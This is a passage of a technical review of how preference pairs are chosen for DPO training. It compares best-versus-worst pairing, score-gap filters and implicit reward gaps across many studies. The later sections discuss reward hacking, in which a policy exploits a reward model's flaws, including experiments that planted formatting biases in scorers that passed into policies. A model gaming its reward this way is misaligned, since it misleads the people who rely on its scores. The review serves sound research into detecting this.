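Two similar experiments from 2026 used larger or newer models, though neither repeated the test exactly. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on code and mathematics. The chosen responses were always correct solutions from a stronger model, and an automatic check confirmed that every rejected response was wrong. Failures from smaller models worked better than the policy's own failures at every size. For a 14-billion-parameter policy, replacing its own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate on coding problems from 59.7% to 63.3%. The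 policy's own failures were often near misses, so the result supports the idea that rejected responses can be too good.

They also tested the other extreme by replacing the rejected responses with gibberish of the same length. At 14 billion parameters and above, this did barely better than ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. Wrong code written for a different prompt beat gibberish, and so did wrong code with its tokens shuffled. A rejected response thus seems to need some connection to the task, but a wide range between near misses and gibberish works. The best source varied with the policy and the task.

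In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the chosen solutions instead. They took all the rejected solutions from one 3-billion-parameter model and the chosen solutions from increasingly capable models, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on the pairs. Widening the difference in capability barely changed the trained model's results in mathematics, the subject of the training data, but steadily improved its results in science and code. Unlike the 2024 experiment, theirs showed no penalty for a wide difference in quality.

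### The overfitting explanation

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline at large $N$ to overfitting. They approximate the expected extremes of a normal sample, which gives a score gap that grows like $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. They then substitute this gap into the DPO loss term $\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, which flattens as the gap grows, and conclude that extreme pairs provide little learning signal, so the policy fits statistical outliers.

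In the DPO loss, $r$ is $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio. The growing gap is between ArmoRM's scores, which are also written $r$ but do not enter the loss. Even if they did, the gaps would be far too small to flatten it. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) used ArmoRM to score responses to the same collection of prompts, and a threshold of 0.13 corresponded to roughly the top 30% of scores. Gaps on that scale are probably a small fraction of a point, and a gap of 0.1 would give a loss of 0.64, close to the starting value of 0.69.

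The evidence offered that the policy memorises outliers is that the training loss fell as $N$, the number of responses sampled per prompt, rose from 5 to 400, while the win rate did not improve. But the policies made only one pass over the data, so the loss on each batch was measured on pairs the policy had not yet trained on. A low loss therefore means that the policy can order new pairs of the same kind, not that it has memorised outliers. The policy learned to tell the best of 400 responses from the worst, but this was less useful than learning to tell the best from a merely poor one.

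### Rival explanations

Several other explanations fit the decline, and only one of them involves the scorer's errors.

The lowest-scoring of 400 responses may repeat itself, break off or ignore the prompt. A policy that almost never produces such text has little to gain from learning to avoid it. The gibberish experiment suggests that DPO on such pairs does little more than fine-tune on the chosen responses. That would fit the policy's 18-point gain over the untrained model, which was 7 points less than it could have been. Xiao and colleagues don't describe their lowest-scoring responses.

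*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes squeezing, in which pushing down the probability of an already very unlikely response can also lower the probability of other responses, including the chosen one. The implicit reward gap keeps growing while this happens. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that rejected responses dominate the DPO loss, which may be why the bottom extreme of the score distribution matters more than the top.

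There are two reasons to doubt that squeezing is the main cause. First, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect is weaker when the policy wrote the rejected response, as it did here. Second, Cai and colleagues found that less likely rejected responses worked better. For each prompt, they took eight wrong programs from one model and selected among them by probability under the reference model, keeping only prompts where the selected programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, favouring the less likely ones gave a success rate of 63.1%, against 61.9% for the more likely ones. But the least likely of eight programs may still be far from the worst of 400 responses.

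Some of the lowest-scoring responses may be decent answers that ArmoRM underrates. DPO would then train the policy to avoid good responses, and the decline would come from amplified scorer error. This is plausible because, as mentioned earlier, reward models and people agree only weakly about low-ranked items.

Wrong labels may do less harm than one would expect, however. *Decomposing the Delta* reports an experiment on 3,500 mathematics problems in which DPO improved the model even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% for all four combinations of right and wrong solutions. Scorer errors also can't explain why the source of rejected responses mattered in Cai and colleagues' experiments, since an automatic check had confirmed that all of those responses were wrong.

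**Easy pairs.** If the policy quickly learns to separate the two responses, the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks and the policy stops learning from it. Lee, Lee and Chang make this argument about trivially poor rejected responses. This version of the saturation argument is sound because it concerns the policy's own log-ratios, but their experiment supports it only indirectly. They rewrote unclear prompts, which raised the scores of both the best and the worst responses, and the length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3-8B policy rose from 11.9% to 18.8%. The improvement could have come from the better chosen responses or from the better rejected ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Xiao and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01, so a pair's weight halves only when the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by about 110.

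*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that handle images and text, reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about easy pairs. It argues that their loss is small, but the gradient from the rejected response often stays large and noisy. If so, the problem would be that these pairs affect training too much, not too little.

**Settings tuned for small samples.** Xiao and colleagues took their set-up from Meng and colleagues, who sampled five responses. Xiao and colleagues used the same $\beta$ for every pairing. The separate-sample target for best-versus-worst pairing depends on $N$ and $\beta$ only through $(N-1)/\beta$, which is about 100 times larger with 400 samples than with five. With 400 samples, the policy may simply have moved too far from the reference model. One pass over the data would not bring it near that target, but could still push it further than the original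 settings were meant to allow.

Pukdee and colleagues showed that large samples leave out comparisons between middling responses. This can't be the whole explanation, because pairs taken at two standard deviations above and below the mean also leave out those comparisons, yet gave the best result.

### How to tell them apart

Each of the remaining explanations suggests something to measure and a change that should restore the win rate at $N = 400$.

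| Explanation | Measurement | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Broken text | Share of lowest-scoring responses that repeat, break off or ignore the prompt, compared with those at mean minus 2 SD | Discard broken responses, then reject the lowest-scoring of the rest |
| Squeezing | Probability of the rejected response under the reference model, and of the chosen one during training | Reject equally low-scoring responses that the reference model finds more likely |
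| Scorer errors | Ratings of the lowest-scoring responses by people or an unrelated scorer | Reject only responses that a second scorer also puts near the bottom |
| Easy pairs | Gradient weight of each pair over the course of training | Lower $\beta$, so that the weights shrink later |
| Settings tuned for small samples | Distance of the policy from the reference model | Raise $\beta$ or train for fewer steps |

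A sweep over $\beta$ would separate the last two explanations, because one calls for a higher $\beta$ and the other for a lower one. Checking for broken text and scorer errors is easier still, since it needs only the responses, not further training. People could compare the lowest-scoring response with the one two standard deviations below the mean, without seeing the scores. A few hundred prompts would probably be enough. If people often preferred the lowest-scoring response, scorer errors would be a likely cause. If the lowest-scoring responses were mostly broken text, the scorer would have ordered the pairs correctly, but the pairs would have been uninformative.

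## Whether to keep pairs with large, moderate or small score gaps

A developer can also control how extreme the pairs are by filtering them by score gap. Different researchers have recommended large, moderate and small gaps, and one group found that the choice hardly matters. They disagree partly because filtering by gap has effects besides changing how extreme the pairs are.

### A filter also selects prompts

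In the normal model, a gap filter and a pairing rule that produce the same gaps also produce the same mix of quality and error. For example, keeping the tenth of random pairs with the widest gaps gives an average gap of 2.9 standard deviations. The chosen response is then the better one in 97.5% of pairs, and it has more of a quirk with a correlation of 0.2 in 66%. Both figures lie between those for best-versus-worst pairs drawn from five samples and from 20.

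That calculation measures each gap in standard deviations of the scores for its own prompt. Real filters measure it in points, and scores vary more on some prompts than on others. Best-versus-worst pairing takes one pair from every prompt, whereas a filter for large gaps takes most of its pairs from prompts with widely spread scores. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point on half the prompts and 2 points on the other half. Among random pairs with a gap above 3 points, 89% come from the prompts with the 2-point standard deviation.

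Scores may spread widely for a good reason, such as a hard question that the policy answers correctly about half the time, or because the scorer rewards an irrelevant feature that only some responses have. For example, a scorer might measure quality accurately except that it adds 2 undeserved points for headings. Suppose half the responses have headings on half the prompts, and none do on the other prompts. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and is unrelated to headings. Random pairing then gives the following pairs.

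| Score gap | Share of all pairs | Pairs in the wrong order | Imbalance in headings | Pairs from prompts where some responses have headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 45% | 9% | 6% | 42% |
| 1 to 2 | 31% | 21% | 20% | 48% |
| 2 to 3 | 16% | 0% | 41% | 61% |
| Above 3 | 9% | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| No filter | 100% | 11% | 21% | 50% |

Keeping only pairs with score gaps above 3 removes every mislabelled pair, because the undeserved 2-point bonus for headings can't produce such a gap unless the chosen response is also better. However, this filter more than triples the imbalance in headings. Keeping moderate gaps of 1 to 2 points doesn't change the imbalance, but these pairs include most of the labelling mistakes. If the bonus were smaller, these ranges would shift, but a high threshold would still favour prompts where some responses have headings and others don't.

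The filter that keeps only pairs with score gaps above 3 also discards 91% of the pairs. Unless the researchers use the same number of pairs for each filter, differences between the filters' results will partly reflect how long the policies trained.

### Moderate gaps and what changes with them

The main evidence for moderate gaps comes from *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which did keep the numbers of pairs about equal. The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama model. For each prompt, they collected four responses from this model and four from a pool of other open models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct graded each response from 0 to 9. They trained with DPO for one pass over 30,000 pairs and averaged the results over six benchmarks for conversation, reasoning, code and mathematics.

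Models trained on pairs with a score gap of 2 or 3 scored on average 1.29 points higher than models trained on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points higher than models trained on pairs with a gap of 4 or more. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, these differences were 0.2 and 11.8 points. He and colleagues explain that a gap of 1 is often noise, while a gap of 4 or more makes the comparison so easy that the policy overfits. Key experiments gave consistent results with other prompts and another grader.

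These sets differed in more than their score gaps, however. In a separate test, He and colleagues graded five responses to each prompt and sorted the prompts by the variance of the grades. Prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less worked best, with gains of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. Two grades 4 points apart would raise the variance of the five to at least 1.6, so a filter for gaps of 4 or more would exclude all of these prompts. The poor result for wide gaps may be largely due to the prompts in that set.

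The responses probably also differed in which models wrote them. One model in the pool, Phi-3-mini, had an average grade of 3.6, while the other 16 averaged between 5.5 and 7.1. Its responses are probably common among the rejected ones in the pairs with the widest score gaps, so the policy could lower its loss just by writing less like Phi-3-mini. Such a pattern lowered benchmark scores in another of their experiments. When the policy's own responses were paired with those of other models and either could be the chosen one, the average over three benchmarks was 29.4. It fell to 23.4 when the policy had written every chosen response and other models every rejected one, and to 15.9 when the roles were reversed.

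The grade of the chosen response mattered more than the gap. With the distribution of gaps held fixed, pairs whose chosen response was graded 8 or 9 did 9.35 points better than pairs whose chosen response was graded 6 or less. This probably doesn't explain why wide gaps did badly, since a response needs a fairly good grade to lead another by 4 points. But it suggests that a developer with a limited budget should look at the chosen responses before tuning the gap.

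The 5.42-point difference also overstates what a developer would gain from filtering by gap, because few would train only on the widest gaps. Gaps of 0 and 1 were the most common in the data, and the wider the gap, the rarer it was. When He and colleagues added their recommendations one at a time, with 14,000 pairs, restricting the data to moderate gaps raised the average from 42.15 to 42.60. Requiring high grades for the chosen responses then raised it to 43.96. Replacing a 27-billion-parameter reward model with the Llama grader added 1.4 points, which was also more than the 0.45 points from the gap filter.

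The grader's scores showed no significant relationship with response length, so length bias probably doesn't explain why wide gaps failed. Other grader biases might, but they can't be identified from the benchmark averages.

### The case for large gaps

The usual argument for large gaps is the one for best-versus-worst pairing: the wider the gap, the more likely the pair is in the right order. *RS-DPO* (2024) turns it directly into an algorithm. It samples $k$ responses from the policy, scores them with a reward model, and examines every possible pair. A pair enters the dataset if

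$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\tau}\right) > \eta, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) > \tau\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

With a Bradley-Terry scorer and $\tau = 1$, the left side of the first condition is the scorer's probability that the chosen response is better. Requiring 90% confidence therefore means keeping only pairs with a score gap above 2.2 points. Because the algorithm keeps every qualifying pair, a prompt with eight samples can supply from 0 to 28 pairs, so the selection of prompts described above is particularly strong here.

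A related reason, given by Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) in *Less is More*, is that noisy pairs shrink the parameters the model learns. The Bradley-Terry formula illustrates this. If one response is always better than another but 10% of the labels are wrong, the best-fitting difference in reward is only $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2. With 30% wrong labels, it is 0.85. Deng and colleagues therefore look for pairs with wide gaps, combining score gaps from reward models with the implicit reward gap into one probability that the chosen response is better. In repeated rounds of DPO on newly sampled responses, training on a quarter of the new pairs gave an improvement of roughly 3%.

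Combining several sources should help against a quirk that only one of them has, but not against a preference that they all share.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares gap sizes more directly. Its prompts contain several explicit constraints, such as a word limit, and GPT-4o-mini checks each response against each constraint. The gap is the number of constraints that exactly one of the two responses meets.

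This differs from subtracting total scores. Suppose one response meets constraints A, B, C and D, and another meets D, E and F. Their totals differ by only one, but they differ on five constraints, and the response with the higher total is worse on two of them. DPO on this pair would partly teach the policy to ignore E and F. In the paper's samples of five responses per query, 77% of queries had two responses with different totals, but only 63% had a pair in which the chosen response was at least as good on every constraint. A score gap from an ordinary reward model can hide the same kind of trade-off, because the score also combines many features into one number.

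Huang and colleagues remove the conflict by rewriting the prompt. They replace each constraint that the chosen response failed with its opposite, so "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words", and the chosen response meets every constraint in the prompt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of 5,000 such pairs, one for each gap size. The resulting policies met 83.2% of the constraints in SysBench, a test with system prompts, when the gap was 3 or more, 82.9% when it was 2 and 80.9% when it was 1.

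They conclude that wider gaps are better, but the data mainly show that a gap of 1 is too small. A gap of 2 beat a gap of 3 or more by 0.4 and 0.1 points on two stricter SysBench measures. On Multi-IF, a second benchmark, the widest gaps beat a gap of 2 by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

Labelling mistakes are a plausible reason that pairs with narrow gaps are less useful. If two responses differ on one constraint and the grader misjudged it, the pair contains no real difference. If they differ on three, the grader would have to misjudge all three to produce the same result. The loss function in this method also requires a larger implicit reward gap for pairs that differ on more constraints, so training uses information about the size of the gap that plain DPO ignores.

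### Raising the threshold with little effect

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, varied the minimum score gap over almost its whole range and found little difference. They ran the experiments in 2024 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Direct Nash Optimization, which repeats sampling, grading and DPO over three rounds. For each prompt, GPT-4o graded five responses from the policy and one of its own from 0 to 6. Any response graded 5 or higher could be the chosen one, and any response graded lower than it by at least the minimum gap could be the rejected one.

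The method's own reason for a minimum gap is that DPO treats every pair as a full win, whereas the loss in the method's original theory gives a pair only partial credit when the difference in quality is small. Keeping only pairs with large gaps is meant to make this approximation harmless. Tsai and colleagues point out that the theory measures quality as a win probability between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, even the largest possible difference gets a credit of only $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. A wide gap in rubric grades therefore doesn't show that the approximation is accurate.

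The table shows the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2. Before this training, the model's win rate was 31.7% and its responses averaged 2,237 characters.

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Mean grade of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length of the policy's responses (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60% | 2,978 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72% | 2,931 |
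| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99% | 2,619 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38% | 2,551 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13% | 2,542 |

The win rates span 2.4 points with no clear trend. Each comes from a single training run, and the sampling error of an ordinary win rate on this test is up to 1.9 points, so the threshold may have had no effect. The mean grade of the chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0 throughout, so the filter mainly changed the rejected responses. Pan and colleagues also found that changing the rejected responses matters little.

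The number of pairs makes the result more surprising. At 32 pairs per update, one pass over 1,815 pairs takes about 57 updates, compared with up to 4,650 updates for the lowest threshold. Each wide-gap pair may be much more useful, or a few dozen updates on any pairs might have been enough. A run on 1,815 narrow-gap pairs would distinguish these explanations, but the experiment included neither that run nor one without a filter.

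Response length is the only direct evidence here about length bias. The policy's responses grew by 741 characters with a minimum gap of 1 and by 305 with a minimum gap of 5, whereas one would expect more growth at the higher threshold if wide gaps strengthened a preference for long answers. But a policy that makes 80 times fewer updates has less opportunity to change its length. GPT-4o's responses, which tend to be shorter than the policy's, also made up 35% to 38% of the chosen responses at the higher thresholds, up from about 30%. The length data are some evidence that wide gaps don't greatly increase length bias in the finished policy, but they don't show that a wide-gap pair carries less length bias than a narrow one.

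GPT-4o graded the training responses, wrote some of them, provided the opposing answers in the test and judged the results. A policy that had learned GPT-4o's quirks would have looked better in this test at any threshold.

### Gaps measured by the policy

Recommendations to use small gaps usually concern the implicit reward gap, which is a different quantity from the score gap. The scorer sets the score gap before training, while the implicit reward gap changes with each policy update.

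The two gaps also have different units. An implicit reward gap adds up differences in log-probability over all the tokens of a response, so long responses can produce large gaps from small changes per token. It is negative when the policy has moved towards the rejected response, whereas a score gap can't be negative if the same scorer was used to pick the chosen response.

In the egg example, the score gap between the complete guide (A) and the broken-off answer (E) is 5.5 points, whichever policy is being trained. The implicit reward gap for this pair would be near zero for a policy that has not learned to finish its answers, and large for one that has. A small implicit reward gap means that the policy has not yet learned the preference. This may be because the preference is subtle, the label is wrong, or the scorer has a quirk that the policy doesn't share.

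Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. They measured the gaps with an already preference-tuned Llama-3-8B model, then trained a different 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the selected pairs. GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Smallest implicit gaps (10%) | Random 10% | All pairs |
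|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human votes) | 17.92% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.74% |

The selected pairs beat random ones on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Sampling error on 805 questions is about 1.4 points at these win rates, so the consistency across datasets is more persuasive than any single difference. SDPO, a rival method that favours pairs with large implicit reward gaps and low reward-model uncertainty, did worse on every dataset, by 1.3 to 3.1 points.

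The theoretical justification is weaker than the results. Qi and colleagues argue that a pair influences training most when its implicit reward gap is near zero, because DPO then gives it a large weight in the gradient. But they calculate the gap with the model that selects the data, not the model being trained. In the model being trained, every pair starts with a gap of zero and therefore has the same weight. So they must also assume that pairs that are hard for one model are hard for others. In support, they report that three different selecting models led to reward models of similar accuracy.

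They also rank the gaps by signed value, so the most negative come first. These are the pairs that the selecting model would order the opposite way from their labels. Some must be labelling mistakes, and DPO will give them more weight as training goes on if the new policy also favours the rejected responses. Others may be useful counterexamples to habits the selecting model picked up in its own preference tuning. For instance, if that model had learned to favour headings, pairs whose chosen response is plain would rank near the top.

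The lengths in the Skywork data fit this idea only weakly. Rejected responses were on average 280 tokens longer than chosen ones across the whole dataset and 308 tokens longer in the selected pairs. Both responses in the selected pairs were also longer than average. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models, choosing the longest pairs gave about a quarter of the improvement over random selection, so length explains some but not most of the benefit.

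### Whether a pair's value depends on the model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, dispute that some pairs are good for every model. They measure a pair's influence by multiplying its gradient by the average gradient over a set of held-out pairs. The product is large when a small training step on the pair would also lower the loss on the held-out pairs.

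Zhang and colleagues split 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two models, of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, on each third. The third with the lowest influence made the models prefer the wrong response on test pairs. With the highest third, the test loss first fell and then rose, because the models greatly widened the gap on some pairs while doing worse on many others. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily. They attribute this to noise in the held-out labels, which makes extreme influence values unreliable.

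Computing influence took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs with the larger of these models, so they replaced it with two quick measures. One is the implicit reward gap of the policy after a short first round of training. The other is the difference in loss between that policy and a copy trained on the held-out pairs. They kept a pair only if both values were in the middle of their ranges.

On AlpacaEval questions, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained on the 64% of UltraFeedback pairs selected in this way won 87.1% of comparisons with its untuned version. It won 78.4% when trained on all the pairs and 75.9% when trained on a random 64%. Selecting the same number of pairs by GPT-4's scores gave 81.1%, and selecting them with a reward model gave 83.8%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward model's selection again did better than all the pairs (69.4% against 63.9%), but the selection by GPT-4's scores did not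 (63.8%). The selected sets overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families.

These results make it plausible that the best data differ between models, although measurement noise could explain part of the difference in selections. They are weaker evidence about whether the selected data are free of quirks. GPT-4 labeled both the held-out and training pairs, so a pair counts as valuable if it helps the policy agree with GPT-4, even if it does so by teaching the policy a consistent quirk in GPT-4's ratings.

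Zhang and colleagues also tested *RS-DPO*, which keeps pairs with large score gaps. It reached 84.8% with Llama, below their own method, but 74.1% with Qwen, where their method reached 71.5%. RS-DPO samples new responses from the policy, while the other methods used existing ones, so its gains may come from the new responses rather than from keeping large gaps.

### Which results conflict

The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

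| Work | Scorer and scale | Source of responses | Equal numbers of pairs? | Judge | Best gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 0 to 9 | The policy and 16 other open models | Yes, about equal | Six benchmarks, some with model judges and some with checkable answers | 2 or 3 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, number of differing constraints | The policy's starting model | Yes, 5,000 each | Two benchmarks that count satisfied constraints | 3 or more, barely ahead of 2 |
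| Tsai and colleagues | GPT-4o, 0 to 6 | The policy and GPT-4o | No, 1,815 to 148,764 | GPT-4o | No clear difference |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit reward gap of another tuned model | Existing datasets | Yes, except for the full datasets | GPT-4o | The smallest 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Implicit reward gap of the policy, plus a difference in loss | UltraFeedback | Yes, except for the full dataset | GLM-4-Plus | The middle of the range |

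The recommendations to choose small implicit reward gaps and large score gaps are compatible, since the scorer can separate a pair widely when the policy does not. Such pairs offer the most to learn if the scorer is right, but if it is wrong, training on them can teach the policy biases that it didn't already have.

Huang and colleagues also mostly agree with He and colleagues. Both groups found that a gap of 2 works better than a gap of 1. They differ on the widest gaps, but one group's was three constraints and the other's was four points out of nine, which are not equivalent distances. The meaning of "moderate" also varies across this literature, since the best pairing Xiao and colleagues found has an expected gap that only about one random pair in 200 would reach.

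He and colleagues found wide gaps harmful, but Tsai and colleagues did not, although both used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters and whole-number grades from a language model. Several differences could explain the conflict. Tsai and colleagues trained their policies on the widest gaps for so few updates that harm may not have had time to develop. Their low thresholds also included pairs with wide gaps, whereas He and colleagues compared separate bands. In addition, all the chosen responses in Tsai and colleagues' data had high grades.

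Pan and colleagues varied only the rejected responses and found no such harm from wide gaps, so the harm that He and colleagues found is more likely to have come from the prompts or the mixture of models than from the gap itself. Repeating He and colleagues' comparison with one pair from each gap band for every prompt, and with all responses from a single model, would show whether the gap itself does harm.

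The other real conflict is over the implicit reward gap. Qi and colleagues prefer pairs with the lowest gaps, which Zhang and colleagues would discard. Both trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters and used UltraFeedback, but the stage of training at which they measured the gap may matter. Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between the gap and a pair's influence was up to 0.67 early in training but had fallen to 0.06 for one model after five passes over the data. Qi and colleagues measured gaps with a fully tuned model, so those gaps may be a poor guide to influence, and their method beat random selection on UltraFeedback by only 0.9 points. The evidence for discarding both the highest and lowest gaps is stronger, although that method also benefited from a model trained on held-out pairs.

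## Whether policies trained on these pairs pick up the scorer's quirks

The experiments on gaps and positions judged policies mainly by win rates and benchmark scores, which don't measure whether a policy has learned its scorer's quirks. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*. They measured how strongly existing scorers favor certain formats and built two such preferences into their own reward models. They then used those models to make best-versus-worst pairs and counted how often the trained policies used the favored formats.

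### The same response with and without a format

The test of the scorers used responses from seven open models to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Responses that contained a given format were paired with copies that lacked it but were otherwise identical, which gave 200 pairs per format. The table shows how often each scorer favored the version with the format, with ties counted as half.

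| Scorer | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| Pairwise model (Llama-3-8B) | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX retrained to reduce bias) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| Zephyr (implicit reward) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

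Nearly all the scorers prefer bold text, but the preference for emojis ranges from 15% to 97%, so its direction depends on which scorer a developer chooses. ArmoRM, which scored the pairs in many of the experiments described earlier, almost always favored bold text and usually scored responses with links lower. Its results for lists and emojis are within sampling error of 50%, or no preference. The 50% entry for Zephyr and lists is doubtful because the paper's appendix gives 82%.

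A rate of 98% shows that the preference for bold text is consistent, but not how large it is. The bonus could be as small as the hundredth of a point for headings in the earlier example, which was enough to decide ties. It can also be large enough to reverse a real difference. In two examples, GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, but reversed the ranking once A had bold text (and, in one case, a numbered list).

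### From a planted bias to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models whose biases they knew. They started from UltraFeedback pairs with a score gap above 1 and removed the samples that contained the formats in question. A Llama-3-8B reward model trained on the rest favored bold text in 57.5% of the test pairs and lists in 51%. Adding a few hundred pairs (0.7% of the data) in which only the preferred response had the format raised these figures to 88% for bold and 77.5% for lists.

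Four reward models each scored five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 59,000 prompts: the baseline, one with a planted bias for bold text, one with a bias for lists, and one with both. For each reward model, a policy was then trained with DPO for two passes on the best and worst of the five responses. All four policies used more bold text and more lists than the starting model. The policy from the reward model biased toward bold text used more bold text than the baseline policy, and the policy from the one with both biases used more of both formats.

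Because only the scorer changed between these runs, the extra formatting is good evidence that a quirk can pass from scorer to policy through best-versus-worst pairs. But the policy trained with the baseline scorer also used more lists, although lists barely affected that scorer's ratings. Part of the increase must therefore have another cause. Perhaps the scorer gave higher ratings to detailed answers, which often contain lists, or DPO made the responses longer. Comparing the policy only before and after training would have made the whole increase look like an effect of the quirk.

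A further experiment trained Llama-3-8B-SFT, which rarely used bold text, using the reward model with both biases as the scorer. It compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 prompts each, sampling new responses from the current policy for each round. It also included PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Policy | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (code) |
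|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

After the first of the three rounds, the policy had seen only 20,000 prompts but used about as much formatting as the policy trained on 60,000 at once. Formatting therefore rose a lot with new samples but little with extra pairs. This may be because each round gives the scorer more bold responses to select. If 0.37% of responses contain bold text, at most 1.8% of prompts have a bold response among five samples, so the scorer can rarely choose one. Once the rate reaches 4.2%, up to 19% of prompts have one.

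Every policy in this experiment was trained using a biased scorer, so the table doesn't separate the effects of the planted biases from other causes. Large effects can also occur without a planted bias. Another group trained a policy from the same starting model, using several rounds of DPO and a reward model without planted biases, and that policy used bold text in 41.5% of its responses.

### How much the pairing rule contributed

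Every DPO run in these experiments used the best and worst of five samples, so the results show that a policy can pick up a scorer's quirk from such pairs. They do not show that it picks up more of the quirk than it would from random or moderate-gap pairs from the same scorer.

A test without training fills part of this gap. Zhang and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of $n$ responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the scorer that had both biases, the share of picked responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as $n$ grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the other three scorers. The chosen response is the best of two in a random pair and the best of five in a best-versus-worst pair, so the stronger selection makes chosen responses more formatted. Amplification in the pairs also depends on the formats of the lowest-scoring responses,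 which Zhang and colleagues did not report.

The pairing rule should matter most for rare formats. If the scorer always ranks a rare format first, pairing the best and worst of five responses would make that format the chosen response about two and a half times as often as pairing two at random, as with the degenerate responses in the earlier example. Real scorers are less consistent, so the ratio would usually be smaller.

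The Zephyr row in the first table is weak evidence about another pairing rule, best-versus-random. Zephyr learned from such pairs, rated by GPT-4, yet its implicit reward favored bold text in only 37.5% of pairs, compared with 89.5% for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. The pairing rule could explain this difference, but there are simpler explanations. GPT-4 had rated the training responses on separate criteria such as honesty, and very few of them contained bold text.

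### Benchmarks that miss a formatting habit

Kim and colleagues trained policies on highly selected responses and reported no consistent evidence of reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's flaws. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback pairs. For each prompt, they sampled 16 new responses, scored these and the original chosen response with a Skywork reward model, and used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response. They then repeated this with responses from the newly trained policy. After two rounds, the policy beat one trained on the original pairs in 58.6% of comparisons, but the same reward model that had selected the responses also judged the comparisons.

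To check for reward hacking, they compared the policies on four benchmarks.

| Training data | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 64.0% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Chosen responses replaced once | 62.9% | 55.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Chosen responses replaced twice | 61.6% | 57.1% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

These tests could reveal a loss of knowledge or reasoning ability, but most would miss a change in style. MMLU is multiple-choice and GSM8K is graded only on the final number, so a policy could add headings or flattery to every answer without lowering its score. In the experiment with planted biases, for example, three rounds of DPO raised the policy's use of bold text about 70-fold, while its GSM8K score rose by 3.6 points and its HumanEval score fell by 0.6.

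IFEval is the exception, because it checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, including limits on length and format. A policy that habitually writes long or heavily formatted answers might break those limits. IFEval also had the largest drop, 7.6 points in the second round, which is hard to call stable performance. The drop doesn't prove that the policy exploited the scorer, since a second round of training could also have damaged instruction following in other ways, but these results give little reason to believe that the policy learned no quirks.

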